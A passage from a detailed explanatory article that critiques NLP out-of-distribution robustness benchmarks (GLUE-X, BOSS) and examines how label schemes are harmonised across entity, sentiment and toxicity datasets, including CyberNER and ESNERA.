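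A reader worried about rare but serious failures might prefer the score on the worst dataset, because a good average can hide a low score. But this measure depends heavily on the quality of one dataset. In GLUE-X, every fine-tuned model has its lowest task score on CoLA, so the measure would rank them all by a single set of exam questions.

### Averaging different metrics

CoLA's scores look so low partly because they are on a different scale. GLUE uses accuracy for most tasks, the average of accuracy and F1 for MRPC and QQP, and correlation for STS-B. For CoLA it uses the Matthews correlation multiplied by 100, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. If two labels are equally common and a classifier makes equally many errors on each, an accuracy of 75%, halfway between chance and perfect, corresponds to a Matthews correlation of 50 on this scale.

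Under those conditions, accuracy is (100 + Matthews) / 2, so the fall in ELECTRA-large's Matthews score on CoLA from 74.3 to 37.9 would correspond to a fall in accuracy from about 87% to 69%. The relative drop would be 21% in accuracy, compared with 49% in the Matthews score. Using accuracy for CoLA in the suite average would reduce ELECTRA-large's overall relative drop from 16.3% to 13.5%. CoLA's labels are not really balanced, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

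MRPC has the opposite problem. In the test portion that *PARAPHRASUS* (2024) uses, 67% of the pairs are paraphrases. A program that always answered "paraphrase" would have an accuracy of 67% and an F1 of 80, so its score would be about 74.

One remedy is to rescale each score as (score − chance) / (100 − chance), which puts guessing at 0 on every task. The tasks still differ in difficulty, and *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) warns that rescaling may fail to capture this. Using rankings instead of scores avoids the units, and *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight ways to combine rankings. Printing the score for every dataset is simpler and lets readers leave out a pairing they distrust.

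### Choosing popular datasets

Yang and colleagues selected popular datasets whose labels matched GLUE's. They measured how similar the texts were to GLUE's, but did not use those measurements to choose the datasets. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues against choosing datasets by popularity, because the test set may closely resemble the training set or be too easy to reveal a weakness. It gives the example of SST and IMDb, which both contain film reviews. GLUE-X uses this pair, and ELECTRA-large's small drop in performance on sentiment fits the objection.

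The choice still has practical advantages. Anyone with a model fine-tuned on GLUE can run the outside tests without retraining it, and matching labels avoid many arbitrary decisions about how to merge categories. Other researchers have had years to find faults in popular datasets, as they did with SICK. Nobody picked these datasets to make models fail, so an easy result such as the one on sentiment stays in the average. Choosing only the hardest candidates would almost guarantee a large drop.

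However, two datasets can share label names but use different rules for assigning them, and for MRPC and QQP this seems a more serious problem than similarity of text. Popular datasets are also more likely to have ended up in pretraining data. Yang and colleagues advise caution with their GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 results because they could not check whether those models' training data included the test sets.

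## BOSS: choosing datasets by dissimilarity and difficulty

Popularity guided the choice of datasets in GLUE-X, and Yuan and colleagues wanted a more systematic method. After reviewing 25 earlier works on robustness, including MRQA and GLUE-X, they built BOSS (Benchmark suite for Out-of-distribution robustness), which covers five tasks. Each task has one ID dataset for training and three OOD datasets for testing, for a total of 20 datasets.

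Yuan and colleagues list three principles in their code repository, *ood nlp*. The ID dataset should teach a model enough to handle the task, the datasets should come from different distributions, and the OOD datasets should be challenging. They applied these principles in four steps:

1. Collect candidate datasets with matching labels (for entity recognition, a partial overlap is enough).
2. Choose a large and varied one as the ID dataset.
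3. Discard candidates that come from the same source as the ID dataset or closely resemble it.
4. Fine-tune a model on the ID dataset, test it on the remaining candidates, and prefer those on which it does worst.

BOSS came out in June 2023, and a revised paper followed that October for the NeurIPS conference. The table gives the June preprint's scores for plain fine-tuning, using DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, for entity recognition and T5 for the other tasks. Scores are F1 for entity recognition and question answering, and accuracy for the other tasks.

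| ID dataset and score | OOD dataset | Texts | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, 90.9 | DynaSent | Sentences, many of them meant to fool a classifier | 47.4 |
| | SemEval | Tweets | 49.9 |
| | SST | Sentences from film reviews | 75.2 |
| Civil Comments (news-site comments), 87.2 | AdvCivil | Civil Comments with typos and distracting sentences | 57.5 |
| | Implicit Hate | Tweets | 63.8 |
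| | ToxiGen | Machine-written statements | 68.8 |
| MultiNLI, 89.4 | ANLI | Sentence pairs meant to fool models | 36.2 |
| | ContractNLI | Contracts | 37.1 |
| | WANLI | Machine-written pairs modelled on MultiNLI | 63.3 |
| Few-NERD (Wikipedia), 79.9 | CoNLL | Reuters news | 69.1 |
| | E-NER | Legal documents | 48.0 |
| | WNUT | Social media | 45.5 |
| SQuAD, 93.1 | AdvQA | Questions meant to fool models | 51.2 |
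| | NewsQA | CNN articles | 63.8 |
| | SearchQA | Quiz clues with web snippets | 37.5 |

The average falls from 88.1 on the ID datasets to 54.3 on the OOD ones. This 33.8-point drop is more than twice the 14.6 points that ELECTRA-large lost on GLUE-X. The models and tasks differ, but much of the contrast probably comes from how the two teams chose their datasets.

### Choosing the sentiment datasets

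There were seven candidates for sentiment analysis. Yuan and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews, a very large dataset that covers 29 types of product. They cut the training data to 10,000 reviews for each of three labels, so the variety of products matters more than the original size. DSC, another candidate, also consists of Amazon reviews and therefore doesn't meet the requirement that datasets come from distinct sources.

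To compare the texts of two datasets, they used SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Yuan and colleagues averaged the embeddings within each dataset and took the cosine of the angle between the averages:

similarity(A, B) = 100 × (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the average embeddings of datasets A and B, a · b is their dot product, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The similarity is 100 if the averages point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It is 84.62 for the two sets of film reviews, IMDb and SST, and 24.74 for Amazon reviews and SemEval's tweets.

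Averaging embeddings can hide large differences between the texts in two datasets. For example, if embeddings had just two numbers, half the texts in dataset A might be about sport, with the embedding (1, 0), and half about cooking, with (0, 1). The average would be (0.5, 0.5). If every text in dataset B were about sports nutrition, with the embedding (0.7, 0.7), the two datasets would have a similarity of 100, although each text in A would have a similarity of only about 71 to any text in B. The measure also doesn't use labels, so two datasets containing the same tweets labelled by conflicting rules would have a similarity of 100.

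In the last step, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large on the Amazon reviews. The model scored 90.94 on other Amazon reviews, 92.69 on IMDb, 75.16 on SST, 49.90 on SemEval and 47.38 on DynaSent. Because the model did better on IMDb than on Amazon, and SST covers the same subject as IMDb but is harder, they chose SST for the suite, along with SemEval and DynaSent.

Choosing SST over IMDb lowered the average OOD score for sentiment from 63.3 to 57.5. The model scored 17.5 points lower on SST than on IMDb, and unfamiliar subject matter can't explain the gap because both contain film reviews. SST's texts are much shorter, and some are neutral, while every IMDb review is labelled positive or negative. The model could therefore lose points on SST's neutral texts.

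### Where the criteria conflict

A dataset can be very different from the training data and still be easy, or very similar and still be hard. The table shows how Yuan and colleagues decided some of these cases.

| Candidate | ID dataset | Similarity | Model's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | SQuAD | 96.29 | 51.19 | Kept |
| AdvCivil | Civil Comments | 95.17 | 57.47 | Kept |
| WANLI | MultiNLI | 85.23 | 63.32 | Kept |
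| CoNLL | Few-NERD | 73.76 | 69.10 | Kept |
| CrossNER | Few-NERD | 87.47 | 66.63 | Dropped |
| Natural Questions | SQuAD | 73.50 | 64.54 | Dropped |
| CB | MultiNLI | 68.11 | 63.40 | Dropped |
| HSOL | Civil Comments | 50.96 | 75.98 | Dropped |
| BioNLI | MultiNLI | 2.28 | 77.63 | Dropped |

Yuan and colleagues kept AdvQA and AdvCivil because both are adversarial, meaning designed to expose models' weaknesses. They wanted such a dataset for every task except entity recognition. They argued that AdvQA resembles SQuAD because people wrote its questions to defeat models trained on SQuAD. They found no adversarial dataset for toxicity, so they made AdvCivil by adding typos and distracting sentences to Civil Comments. Three annotators then removed examples that no longer made sense or fitted their label, leaving 823.

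AdvQA and AdvCivil follow their ID datasets closely, so mismatched definitions are less likely to cause low scores on them than elsewhere in the suite. But they test whether a model can withstand attempts to mislead it, and most new text doesn't contain such attempts. Li and colleagues highlight a gap between adversarial robustness and realistic OOD evaluation, and BOSS's averages combine the two.

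BioNLI, which asks whether a conclusion follows from the evidence in a biomedical abstract, was the candidate least similar to MultiNLI. Yuan and colleagues dropped it because the model did well, though its score of 77.63 was nearly 12 points below its ID score. BioNLI has only two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed", so the model didn't have to separate neutral pairs from contradictions. A hospital that wanted to use an NLI model on medical text would still find this result more useful than a score on ANLI. Yuan and colleagues also dropped SQuAD Shifts, the candidate least similar to SQuAD, because the model did well on it.

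Yuan and colleagues didn't always choose datasets by difficulty. CB, a set of 306 examples from news, books and conversation, was as hard as WANLI and less similar to MultiNLI. They dropped CB for its similarity to MultiNLI but kept WANLI because, they argued, a dataset built from MultiNLI should resemble it. They also wrote that the model's scores supported leaving out CrossNER, yet the model did worse on CrossNER than on CoNLL, which they kept. The better reason for leaving out CrossNER is that it and Few-NERD both come from Wikipedia.

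Yuan and colleagues set no fixed limit for similarity either. They judged Natural Questions too similar to SQuAD at 73.50 but accepted CoNLL at 73.76. They also paid less attention to similarity among the OOD datasets. ToxiGen and Implicit Hate have a similarity of 79.79, which is higher than the 76.20 between Civil Comments and OLID, a set of tweets they rejected as too close to the training data.

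Yuan and colleagues compared only the passages for question answering, and only the first sentence or document of each pair for NLI. Their similarity scores therefore don't reflect differences between questions. SearchQA and TriviaQA have a similarity of 94.17, but the model trained on SQuAD scored 37.47 on SearchQA and 73.15 on TriviaQA. Part of this gap is probably because SearchQA takes its questions from an archive of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, where clues are usually statements.

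In general, similarity predicted difficulty poorly. Across the seven candidates for each task, its correlation with the model's score was about −0.5 for question answering, −0.4 for toxicity and +0.3 for NLI. Seven datasets are too few to establish a relationship, but these figures give no reason to expect lower scores on less familiar subject matter.

### Selecting datasets by a model's failures

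Yuan and colleagues preferred difficult datasets because easy ones make models look more robust than they are and soon become outdated. If every model scores 93% on a dataset, a better model has little room to show improvement. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) similarly argues that some popular OOD tests may be outdated and that further work with them is unlikely to teach researchers much. BOSS has lasted better than many of its predecessors, and a 2025 survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models*, describes it as frequently used.

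This is a good reason to use hard datasets when comparing models. But selecting them enlarges the average gap, so the gap isn't a good estimate of how much performance a user would lose on new text. The effect is visible in the three tasks for which the preprint's appendix gives scores on seven candidate datasets.

| Task | ID score | Average, three kept | Average, four dropped | Gap, three kept | Gap, all seven |
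|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 87.2 | 63.4 | 79.0 | 23.8 | 14.9 |
| NLI | 89.4 | 45.5 | 76.0 | 43.9 | 26.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 50.8 | 75.2 | 42.3 | 28.4 |

The average gap over these tasks is 36.7 points with the chosen datasets and 23.2 with all the candidates. Some of the dropped datasets were too similar to the training data, so the second figure isn't a neutral estimate either. Still, the choice of datasets can change the average gap by more than 13 points for the same model.

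Another problem is that BOSS measured difficulty with a single model, which builds that model's weaknesses into the suite. Suppose T5 scores 80 on dataset U and 50 on dataset V, while a rival scores 50 on U and 80 on V, so their averages are equal. If researchers keep the dataset on which T5 does worse, they keep V, and the rival appears to be 30 points better. If they use the rival to choose, they keep U and the result reverses.

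The probe scores seem reproducible. Yuan and colleagues call the model T5-base in some places and T5-large in others, but *SAFT* (2024) includes a new run with T5-large on the NLI datasets. In that run, T5-large scored 89.25 on MultiNLI, 37.19 on ANLI, 38.79 on ContractNLI and 62.66 on WANLI, all within two points of the original figures.

A low score may also mean that a dataset is hard for everyone, including models trained on it. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) therefore distinguishes two drops for a model trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B:

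source drop = (score on A after training on A) − (score on B after training on A)

target drop = (score on B after training on B) − (score on B after training on A)

The source drop is the generalisation gap. If a model trained on A scores 90 on A and 50 on B, the source drop is 40 points. If a model trained on B scores only 55 on B, the target drop is 5 points, so training on B's own data would recover little of the loss. That study covered more than 14,000 domain shifts and found that a harder target domain could often explain a large source drop. BOSS selects datasets by source drop. Twelve of its 15 OOD datasets have their own training data, so researchers can measure the target drop for most of the suite.

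Bad or incompatible labels also produce low scores, so a procedure that selects for low scores will tend to pick datasets with such labels. Amazon's neutral examples are three-star reviews, which often mix praise and complaint, while a tweet that only gives the time of a football match is neutral because it expresses no opinion. A model could understand both texts and still predict the wrong label. The selection procedure has no step that separates such cases from failures to understand the text.

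Label frequencies and text length also make the scores harder to interpret. On ContractNLI, T0-3B and T5-3B, neither of which was fine-tuned on MultiNLI, both scored exactly 46.29, probably because they gave every example the same label. If so, a model that ignored the text would score 9 points higher than the fine-tuned model, which scored 37.06. ContractNLI's documents are also nearly 90 times as long as MultiNLI's first sentences. If the fine-tuned model could read only 512 tokens, as in one of Luo and colleagues' tests, it would often have missed the relevant clause.

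AdvCivil's score has a similar problem. T0-3B scored 10.60 on Civil Comments and 80.92 on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B, with examples in its prompt, scored 89.70 and 20.17. T0-3B probably answered "toxic" nearly every time, and LLaMA-7B "benign". If so, about nine in ten comments in the Civil Comments test set are benign, but about four in five in AdvCivil are toxic.

Suppose a detector clears 91.4% of benign comments and catches 49% of toxic ones, with or without typos. Its expected accuracy is 0.9 × 91.4 + 0.1 × 49, or about 87%, on Civil Comments and 0.2 × 91.4 + 0.8 × 49, or about 57%, on AdvCivil. These are almost exactly the fine-tuned model's scores, even though the attack has no effect on this detector. The attack probably did affect the real model, because Yuan and colleagues balanced the labels in training, and a model trained that way should catch more than half of toxic comments.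 But accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the 30-point drop the attack caused.

Some later work has used the selection rule as a definition of OOD data. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) tests a method that uses a language model to rewrite texts before they are classified. It takes its sentiment and toxicity datasets from BOSS and treats datasets as OOD if the ID model performs poorly on them, without examining why they are hard. Under that definition, a model can't generalise well to OOD data, because any dataset it performed well on would no longer count as OOD.

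### Five robustness methods and plain fine-tuning

Yuan and colleagues used the suite to test five published ways of making models more robust:

- EDA (easy data augmentation) creates extra training texts by replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words.
- FreeLB slightly changes the numbers that represent each word, in whatever direction makes the model more likely to err, and trains on the result.
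- Focal loss gives more weight to examples that the model finds hard.
- Label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less than certain of the correct label.
- The ensemble method trains the main model alongside one that relies on shortcuts, so that the main model has less reason to learn them.

The table compares each method with plain fine-tuning on the same OOD datasets.

| Method | OOD datasets compared | Improved | Average change |
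|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 15 | 9 | +0.9 |
| Label smoothing | 15 | 7 | −0.2 |
| Focal loss | 15 | 8 | −0.4 |
| EDA | 6 | 2 | −1.9 |
| Ensemble | 9 | 1 | −10.5 |

Yuan and colleagues call plain fine-tuning a strong baseline because none of the five methods improved on it consistently. Only FreeLB helped on more than half of the 20 datasets, and no method helped on every dataset within a task. Focal loss, for example, raised the score by 2.5 points on E-NER's legal documents but lowered it by 8.1 on CoNLL's news.

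Even the gains need careful interpretation. FreeLB's largest gain, 44% of its total improvement, was on AdvCivil, where it scored 63.55 compared with 57.47 for plain fine-tuning. But another table in the same preprint lists plain fine-tuning at 50.67 on AdvCivil. The two baseline scores differ by 6.8 points, more than FreeLB's gain.

EDA's one large gain was on ContractNLI, where it scored 46.25, but a model could apparently score 46.29 by always giving the same label. EDA also cut the score on MultiNLI itself from 89.40 to 65.57. A likely reason is that random edits can change the relation between two sentences. If EDA deletes "not" from "The shop is not open", the old label may be wrong.

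Some entries look like copying errors. EDA's four toxicity scores exactly match those of plain fine-tuning, so the table above leaves out the three OOD scores. The ensemble scores 17.79 on both ContractNLI and WANLI. Without those two entries, its average loss falls from 10.5 points to 4.3. The ensemble also scores only 50.72 on Amazon reviews, 40 points below plain fine-tuning, so this version of the method had trouble learning the task at all.

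Yuan and colleagues' choice of datasets makes the main result more convincing. They picked the OOD datasets using the same plain fine-tuning scores that appear in this comparison. If anything, this puts plain fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because the suite concentrates on its failures, where a different method could do better. Four of the five methods still had a lower average than plain fine-tuning.

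A larger model helped more than any of the methods. T5-3B, fine-tuned on the same ID data, gained an average of 2.8 points on the twelve OOD datasets outside entity recognition, compared with 0.9 for FreeLB. T5-3B's average gain on the four ID datasets was only 0.3.

All of these models are now long out of date. In later work, *SAFT*, a method that updates only a small part of a model's weights, had higher OOD scores than conventional fine-tuning on all five BOSS tasks. The comparison uses SAFT's best OOD results, and the share of weights it updates is adjustable. If the researchers chose that share using OOD scores, part of the advantage comes from tuning on the test data.

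## Merging label schemes: entity types, star ratings and toxicity scores

The candidate datasets for BOSS had different kinds of labels. Product reviews had one to five stars, film sentences had scores between 0 and 1, and one entity dataset had 39 types while another had four. To test one model on several of them, Yuan and colleagues had to map the labels onto a single scheme, a step called label harmonisation. The mapping determines which answers count as correct, so changing it can raise or lower a model's score on the same texts.

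### Renaming, merging and removing entity types

Renaming is the simplest operation. CrossNER, a candidate for the entity task, has the label "organisation" where Few-NERD, the training dataset, has "organization". Changing the spelling makes the test no harder or easier if both labels mean the same thing. Even basic grammatical terms can differ in meaning between schemes. Hughes, Souter and Atwell compared schemes for tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on in *Automatic Extraction of Tagset Mappings from Parallel-Annotated Corpora*, and found that corpus projects distinguished proper nouns from common nouns differently, probably without knowing it. In one scheme, "Perspective" in the heading "In Perspective" was tagged as a proper noun, perhaps only because of the capital letter.

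Merging replaces several fine labels with a coarse one. Yuan and colleagues reduced CrossNER's 39 labels to seven of Few-NERD's eight types, so "politician", "scientist" and "writer" all became "person". Some labels did not clearly fit any type. Merging makes the test easier because a model no longer has to tell politicians from writers, but the score no longer measures whether it can.

| CrossNER label | Label after mapping |
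|---|---|
| Book, poem, song, musical genre | Art |
| Magazine, academic journal, album, musical instrument | Product |
| Band, university, political party | Organization |
| Award, theory, programming language | Miscellaneous |

A song is therefore labelled as art, but the album it appears on is labelled as a product. A model that learned to give songs and albums the same label would lose points on one of them. Labelling choices like these may have lowered the CrossNER score that Yuan and colleagues cited as a reason for dropping the dataset.

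Another option is to keep only the labels that two datasets share. WNUT, the social media dataset in BOSS, has six labels. Yuan and colleagues merged "corporation" and "group" into "organization" and renamed "creative work" as "art". That leaves five types, with none for events or buildings. Suppose a model trained on Few-NERD finds 90 of 100 labelled entities in a set of posts and also marks 20 events, all correct under Few-NERD's rules. Those events count as false alarms, so precision is 90/110, recall is 90/100 and F1 is 0.86. If the researchers delete all "event" predictions before scoring, F1 rises to 0.95. Deleting them avoids penalising the model for using a label that WNUT lacks, but the score then covers a narrower task than the one the model learned.

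Sentiment datasets can have the same problem. IMDb has no neutral reviews, but a model trained on three labels may still predict "neutral". Suppose that, for a favourable review, the model's probabilities are 0.45 for neutral, 0.40 for positive and 0.15 for negative. Its prediction is wrong unless the researchers exclude "neutral" as an option, which leaves "positive" as the most probable label.

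### Mismatched labels put a ceiling on the score

Suppose 15 of the 100 entities in a test set are labelled "miscellaneous" but would be events or products under the training data's scheme. A model that finds all 100 and follows the training scheme perfectly gets only 85 right, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 85%. A model that also mislabels a tenth of the other 85 scores 76.5%, and 15 of the 23.5 points it loses come from the difference between the label schemes.

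Changing "event" and "product" to "miscellaneous" before scoring would raise a perfect model's score from 85 to 100, but a model that labelled every event a product would also gain 15 points.

The label "miscellaneous" probably means different things in Few-NERD and CoNLL, the news dataset in BOSS. CoNLL has four entity types: person, organisation, location and miscellaneous. Few-NERD has those four plus building, art, product and event. Yuan and colleagues say that CoNLL needs no mapping because Few-NERD covers all its types. But they also describe converting Few-NERD's other four types to "miscellaneous" to match CoNLL in the experiment they used to select datasets. If that mapping is right, "miscellaneous" is much broader in CoNLL than in Few-NERD, and a model trained on all eight types might label the World Cup an event and be marked wrong.

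It is unclear which label scheme the reported scores use. One appendix says the datasets were aligned with CoNLL for the selection experiment, while another says they were aligned with Few-NERD. The model's scores in the selection experiment and the main results are identical to two decimal places on all four entity datasets in the suite. Merging four types into one would almost certainly have changed at least one score, so both sets of results probably use the same scheme. The instructions for the large language models in BOSS list all eight types, so the ceiling probably applied at least to those models.

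Mismatched labels could account for much of the fine-tuned model's drop from 79.89 on Few-NERD to 69.10 on CoNLL. If the model otherwise did equally well on both, mismatches on 13.5% of CoNLL's entities would explain the entire gap, because 79.89 × 0.865 is 69.10. Scoring the same predictions with eight types and then with four would show how much of the gap disappears.

Even a carefully chosen mapping between label schemes can severely limit the score a program can reach. *TransPOS* (Li, Bankole-Hameed and colleagues, 2022) used two collections of tweets, ARK and Tweebank, whose words have part-of-speech tags under different schemes. The collections share 210 tweets, so every word in those has a tag under both. The team used these tweets to choose the tag-to-tag mapping that gave the best possible match. Translating ARK's tags into Tweebank's still gave the right tag only 88.31% of the time,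 and the other direction gave 89.97%. A program that reproduced ARK's tags perfectly would therefore score about 88% on these tweets once its tags were translated into Tweebank's scheme. Some of the mismatches are probably annotators' mistakes, but those also lower the maximum score.

A fixed mapping fails when the right translation depends on context. Hughes and colleagues counted how often each pair of tags occurred together in a text tagged under two older schemes, Brown and London-Lund. Brown has a tag for words such as "which" when they introduce a question. Its most common London-Lund counterpart covered only 53% of cases and four other tags covered the rest, so always choosing the most common counterpart would get nearly half of these words wrong.

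### Star ratings and toxicity scores

Some labels are points on a scale, which researchers have to divide into categories. For Amazon and Yelp reviews, Yuan and colleagues turned one star into "negative", three into "neutral" and five into "positive", and discarded reviews with two or four. For SST, whose sentences from film reviews have scores from 0 to 1, they divided the range into five equal bands and kept the lowest, middle and highest. A sentence with a score of 0.19 is therefore labelled negative, while one with 0.21 is discarded.

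Dropping the borderline cases removes mild opinions, which people may also find hard to classify. Suppose a model gets 95% of one-, three- and five-star reviews right but only 70% of two- and four-star reviews, counting two stars as negative and four as positive. If two- and four-star reviews make up 30% of the total, accuracy on all reviews is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 70 = 87.5%, but accuracy on a test that leaves them out is 95%. The cleaner labels are useful for comparing models, but a company has to classify its customers' lukewarm reviews too.

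BOSS also doesn't treat all its sentiment datasets the same way. Yuan and colleagues dropped borderline items from Amazon and SST but only balanced the labels in SemEval's tweets. A tweet calling a phone "decent" could therefore stay in the test set, while a similar four-star review would be dropped from the training data, so the model never learned the boundary between mild praise and neutrality. Its much worse performance on SemEval than on SST may partly reflect this, and not just the difference between tweets and film sentences.

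For Civil Comments, they labelled a comment toxic if its toxicity score was 0.5 or more and benign otherwise, so they kept the borderline cases here. Suppose ten people judge each comment, and its score is the share who find it toxic. A comment with five votes is labelled toxic and one with four is labelled benign, although the two may be almost equally rude.

The choice of threshold also changes the label frequencies. Suppose 80 of 1,000 comments score at least 0.5 and another 120 score between 0.3 and 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the share of toxic comments from 8% to 20%, which changes the chance level. Annotators also disagreed about the 120 relabelled comments, so "toxic" now includes milder remarks.

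The hate-speech datasets needed some of their labels merged. HSOL, a set of tweets considered for the suite, has three labels: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither. Yuan and colleagues merged the first two into "toxic". This suits a website that bans all abuse, but the resulting score would be of little use to one that removes only hate speech. In Implicit Hate, which is in the final suite, they merged implicit and explicit hate into "toxic" and treated "not hate" as benign.

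The two mappings conflict over tweets that insult somebody without being hate speech, which would be toxic under HSOL's mapping and could be benign under Implicit Hate's. Civil Comments raises the same difficulty within the suite, because its toxicity scores aren't limited to hate. A detector trained on it may correctly recognise an insult and still be marked wrong on Implicit Hate. One could estimate this effect by counting the insults among the "not hate" tweets that the detector flagged.

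Cleaning the text can also remove the evidence for a label. Yuan and colleagues removed user names, emoji, hashtags and web addresses from the toxicity datasets. If the only insult in a tweet was an emoji, the remaining text is harmless but is still labelled "toxic".

### Converting tag formats

Entity datasets also mark the boundaries of names in different ways. In the BIO format, B marks the first word of an entity, I marks any later word in it, and O marks words outside entities. BIOES adds E for the last word of a multi-word entity and S for a single-word entity.

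| Format | Bank | of | England | opened | in | Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIO | B-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | O | O | B-LOC |
| BIOES | B-ORG | I-ORG | E-ORG | O | O | S-LOC |

Changing every E to I and every S to B converts BIOES to BIO. A program can reverse the conversion without losing information, which makes this the safest of the operations. But it doesn't resolve differences in where a name begins. In a transcript that Hughes and colleagues aligned, "Reverend Sun Myung Moon" was a single four-word name under one scheme, while "Reverend" had its own tag under the other. On an entity test that requires exact boundaries, a model can lose the point for leaving out the title.

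### CyberNER: mapping four security datasets to a standard

BOSS used its training dataset's label scheme as the target for most of its entity work. *CyberNER* (Ech-Chammakhy, Motii and colleagues, 2025) instead used STIX 2.1, a computer-security industry standard for describing threats. It combined four datasets of security texts: CyNER (five entity types), DNRTI (12), AttackER (20) and APTNER (23).

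They first chose 21 STIX types as targets. For each original tag, they read the STIX definitions and looked at examples in the dataset, then assigned the tag to one target or to O, which removes the label. Scripts applied these rules to every example, converted APTNER from BIOES to BIO and combined the results. The table shows some of the rules.

| Target | Original tags | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-Actor | HackOrg, APT, THREAT_ACTOR | Joins three names for hacker groups |
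| File | FILE, MD5, SHA1, SHA2 | Joins files and several kinds of file fingerprint |
| Software | System, OS | Joins operating systems with other software |
| O | S, IDTYL, IMPACT | Removes the label |

Some of the lost information is easy to recover. For example, a program can tell an MD5 fingerprint from a SHA-1 fingerprint by its length. Users can recover the rest only from the original datasets. The four datasets had about 115,000 labelled tokens before harmonisation and 103,248 afterwards, so roughly a tenth lost their labels.

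Two of the removed tags, S and IDTYL, look more like errors than entity types. S is the BIOES prefix for a single-word entity, and IDTYL resembles IDTY, APTNER's tag for identities. If IDTYL is a misspelling, the rule removes labels that it should have mapped to "Identity".

Ech-Chammakhy and colleagues compared the harmonised data with a naive merge that kept more than 50 original tags. The best F1 was 0.569 with the naive merge and 0.736 with harmonised labels, a relative gain of about 30%. They also trained models on each dataset separately. The table gives results for two models, each on a test portion from one source.

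| Training data and labels | RoBERTa on APTNER | DarkBERT on DNRTI |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset only, original labels | 0.781 | 0.871 |
| All four datasets, original labels | 0.448 | 0.601 |
| All four datasets, harmonised labels | 0.699 | 0.800 |

Harmonising the labels recovered about three-quarters of the performance each model lost in the naive merge. The naive merge does damage because the correct tag for a hacker group is APT in one dataset and HackOrg in another, so the model has to predict which dataset a sentence came from to choose the tag.

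The comparison doesn't show how much better the harmonised model became at finding entities, because the labels in the test changed too. If the naive model predicts HackOrg where APTNER has APT, the original test counts this as an error, but both tags map to Threat-Actor. Applying the mapping to the naive model's predictions would remove such errors without retraining. The remaining difference would be a better estimate of the benefit of training on harmonised labels. Ech-Chammakhy and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet separated the effect of harmonisation from changes in the difficulty of the task.

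The results also don't measure generalisation to new sources, since the harmonised model was trained on data from all four. But because the datasets now share labels, researchers could train on three and test on the fourth. Ech-Chammakhy and colleagues list a full cross-dataset evaluation as future work, and cite a study by Jalocha, Schmidt and Michelseen in which a coarser merging of security datasets generalised poorly.

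### ESNERA: letting a program propose the merges

Hand-written rules for merging labels need an expert for every new scheme. *ESNERA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes merges automatically, using two measures of label similarity. It uses three Chinese entity datasets: OntoNotes (18 types), CLUENER (ten) and BosonNER (six).

The first measure, empirical similarity, uses a model trained on one dataset to label the other:

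empirical similarity(A, B) = (entities the model calls A whose actual label is B) / (all entities the model calls A)

If the model calls 100 entities "address" and 70 of them have the label GPE (a geopolitical entity, such as a city or country), the similarity of "address" to GPE is 0.7.

The similarity between two labels depends on the direction of comparison, which can show that one label is part of another. CLUENER has separate labels for books, films and games, while BosonNER has a single label for products. If both models were perfect and the products in the text were books, films and games in equal numbers, everything the CLUENER model labelled as a book would be a product in BosonNER, so the similarity from book to product would be 1. Only a third of what the BosonNER model labelled as a product would be a book in CLUENER, so the similarity from product to book would be 0.33.

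The second measure, semantic similarity, is the cosine between the average embeddings of two labels. BERT embeds each entity using its sentence as context, and these embeddings are averaged for each label. BOSS also compares datasets by the cosine between average embeddings, but it doesn't average by label. CLUENER's "name" and BosonNER's "person_name" score 0.93, and "address" and "location" score 0.65.

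One step in their formulas can't work as printed. It subtracts the label's own average from each embedding, which would remove most of what distinguishes one label from another. For a label with two entities, the final average would be zero. They probably subtracted an average over all entities instead, which would fit their stated aim of removing an offset shared by all labels.

A weight λ combines the two measures:

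combined similarity = (1 − λ) × semantic similarity + λ × empirical similarity

The program merges two labels if their combined similarity exceeds a threshold τ. The two measures can differ widely. CLUENER's "organization" and BosonNER's "org_name" seem to name the same category, and Zhang and colleagues report that they overlap heavily in the models' predictions, but their semantic similarity is only 0.04. Suppose their empirical similarity is 0.7 and τ is 0.5. The labels stay separate if λ is 0.5, because the combined similarity is 0.37, but merge if λ is 0.7, which raises it to 0.502.

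Zhang and colleagues tried five values of λ and nine of τ. For each of the 45 combinations, they fine-tuned a model on the merged data and compared its F1 with that of a model trained without merging. They kept combinations that changed F1 by less than 2% and chose the one that merged the most labels. This selection rule partly explains their finding that merging had little effect on performance. They describe making these comparisons on the test set, so the final scores may also be slightly too favourable.

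The method maps each label to only one target. BosonNER's "time" resembles two OntoNotes labels, DATE (0.77) and TIME (0.40), and the program maps it to DATE. In the merged data, a clock time would then be labelled TIME if it came from OntoNotes but DATE if it came from BosonNER. Splitting BosonNER's "time" would solve this new definition mismatch, but a program that maps whole labels can't do that.

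Labels that exist in only one dataset cause a different problem. OntoNotes labels percentages and CLUENER doesn't, so a model trained on both would learn from CLUENER's texts that percentages aren't entities. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on OntoNotes and used its predictions to fill in the missing labels. This is reasonable for training data, and they report that the merged data also improved performance on a small financial dataset. Doing the same in a test set would mean scoring models against another model's predictions, which could be wrong.

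Automatic matching also struggles with labels that are close in meaning. *Label Alignment and Reassignment with Generalist Large Language Model for Enhanced Cross-Domain* (2024) describes a similar method that matches labels using a model's predictions. The method had trouble separating "person" from "politician" and "event" from "election" until the researchers added an outside source of knowledge. In BOSS, a person merged both pairs by hand.

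### Recording the mapping

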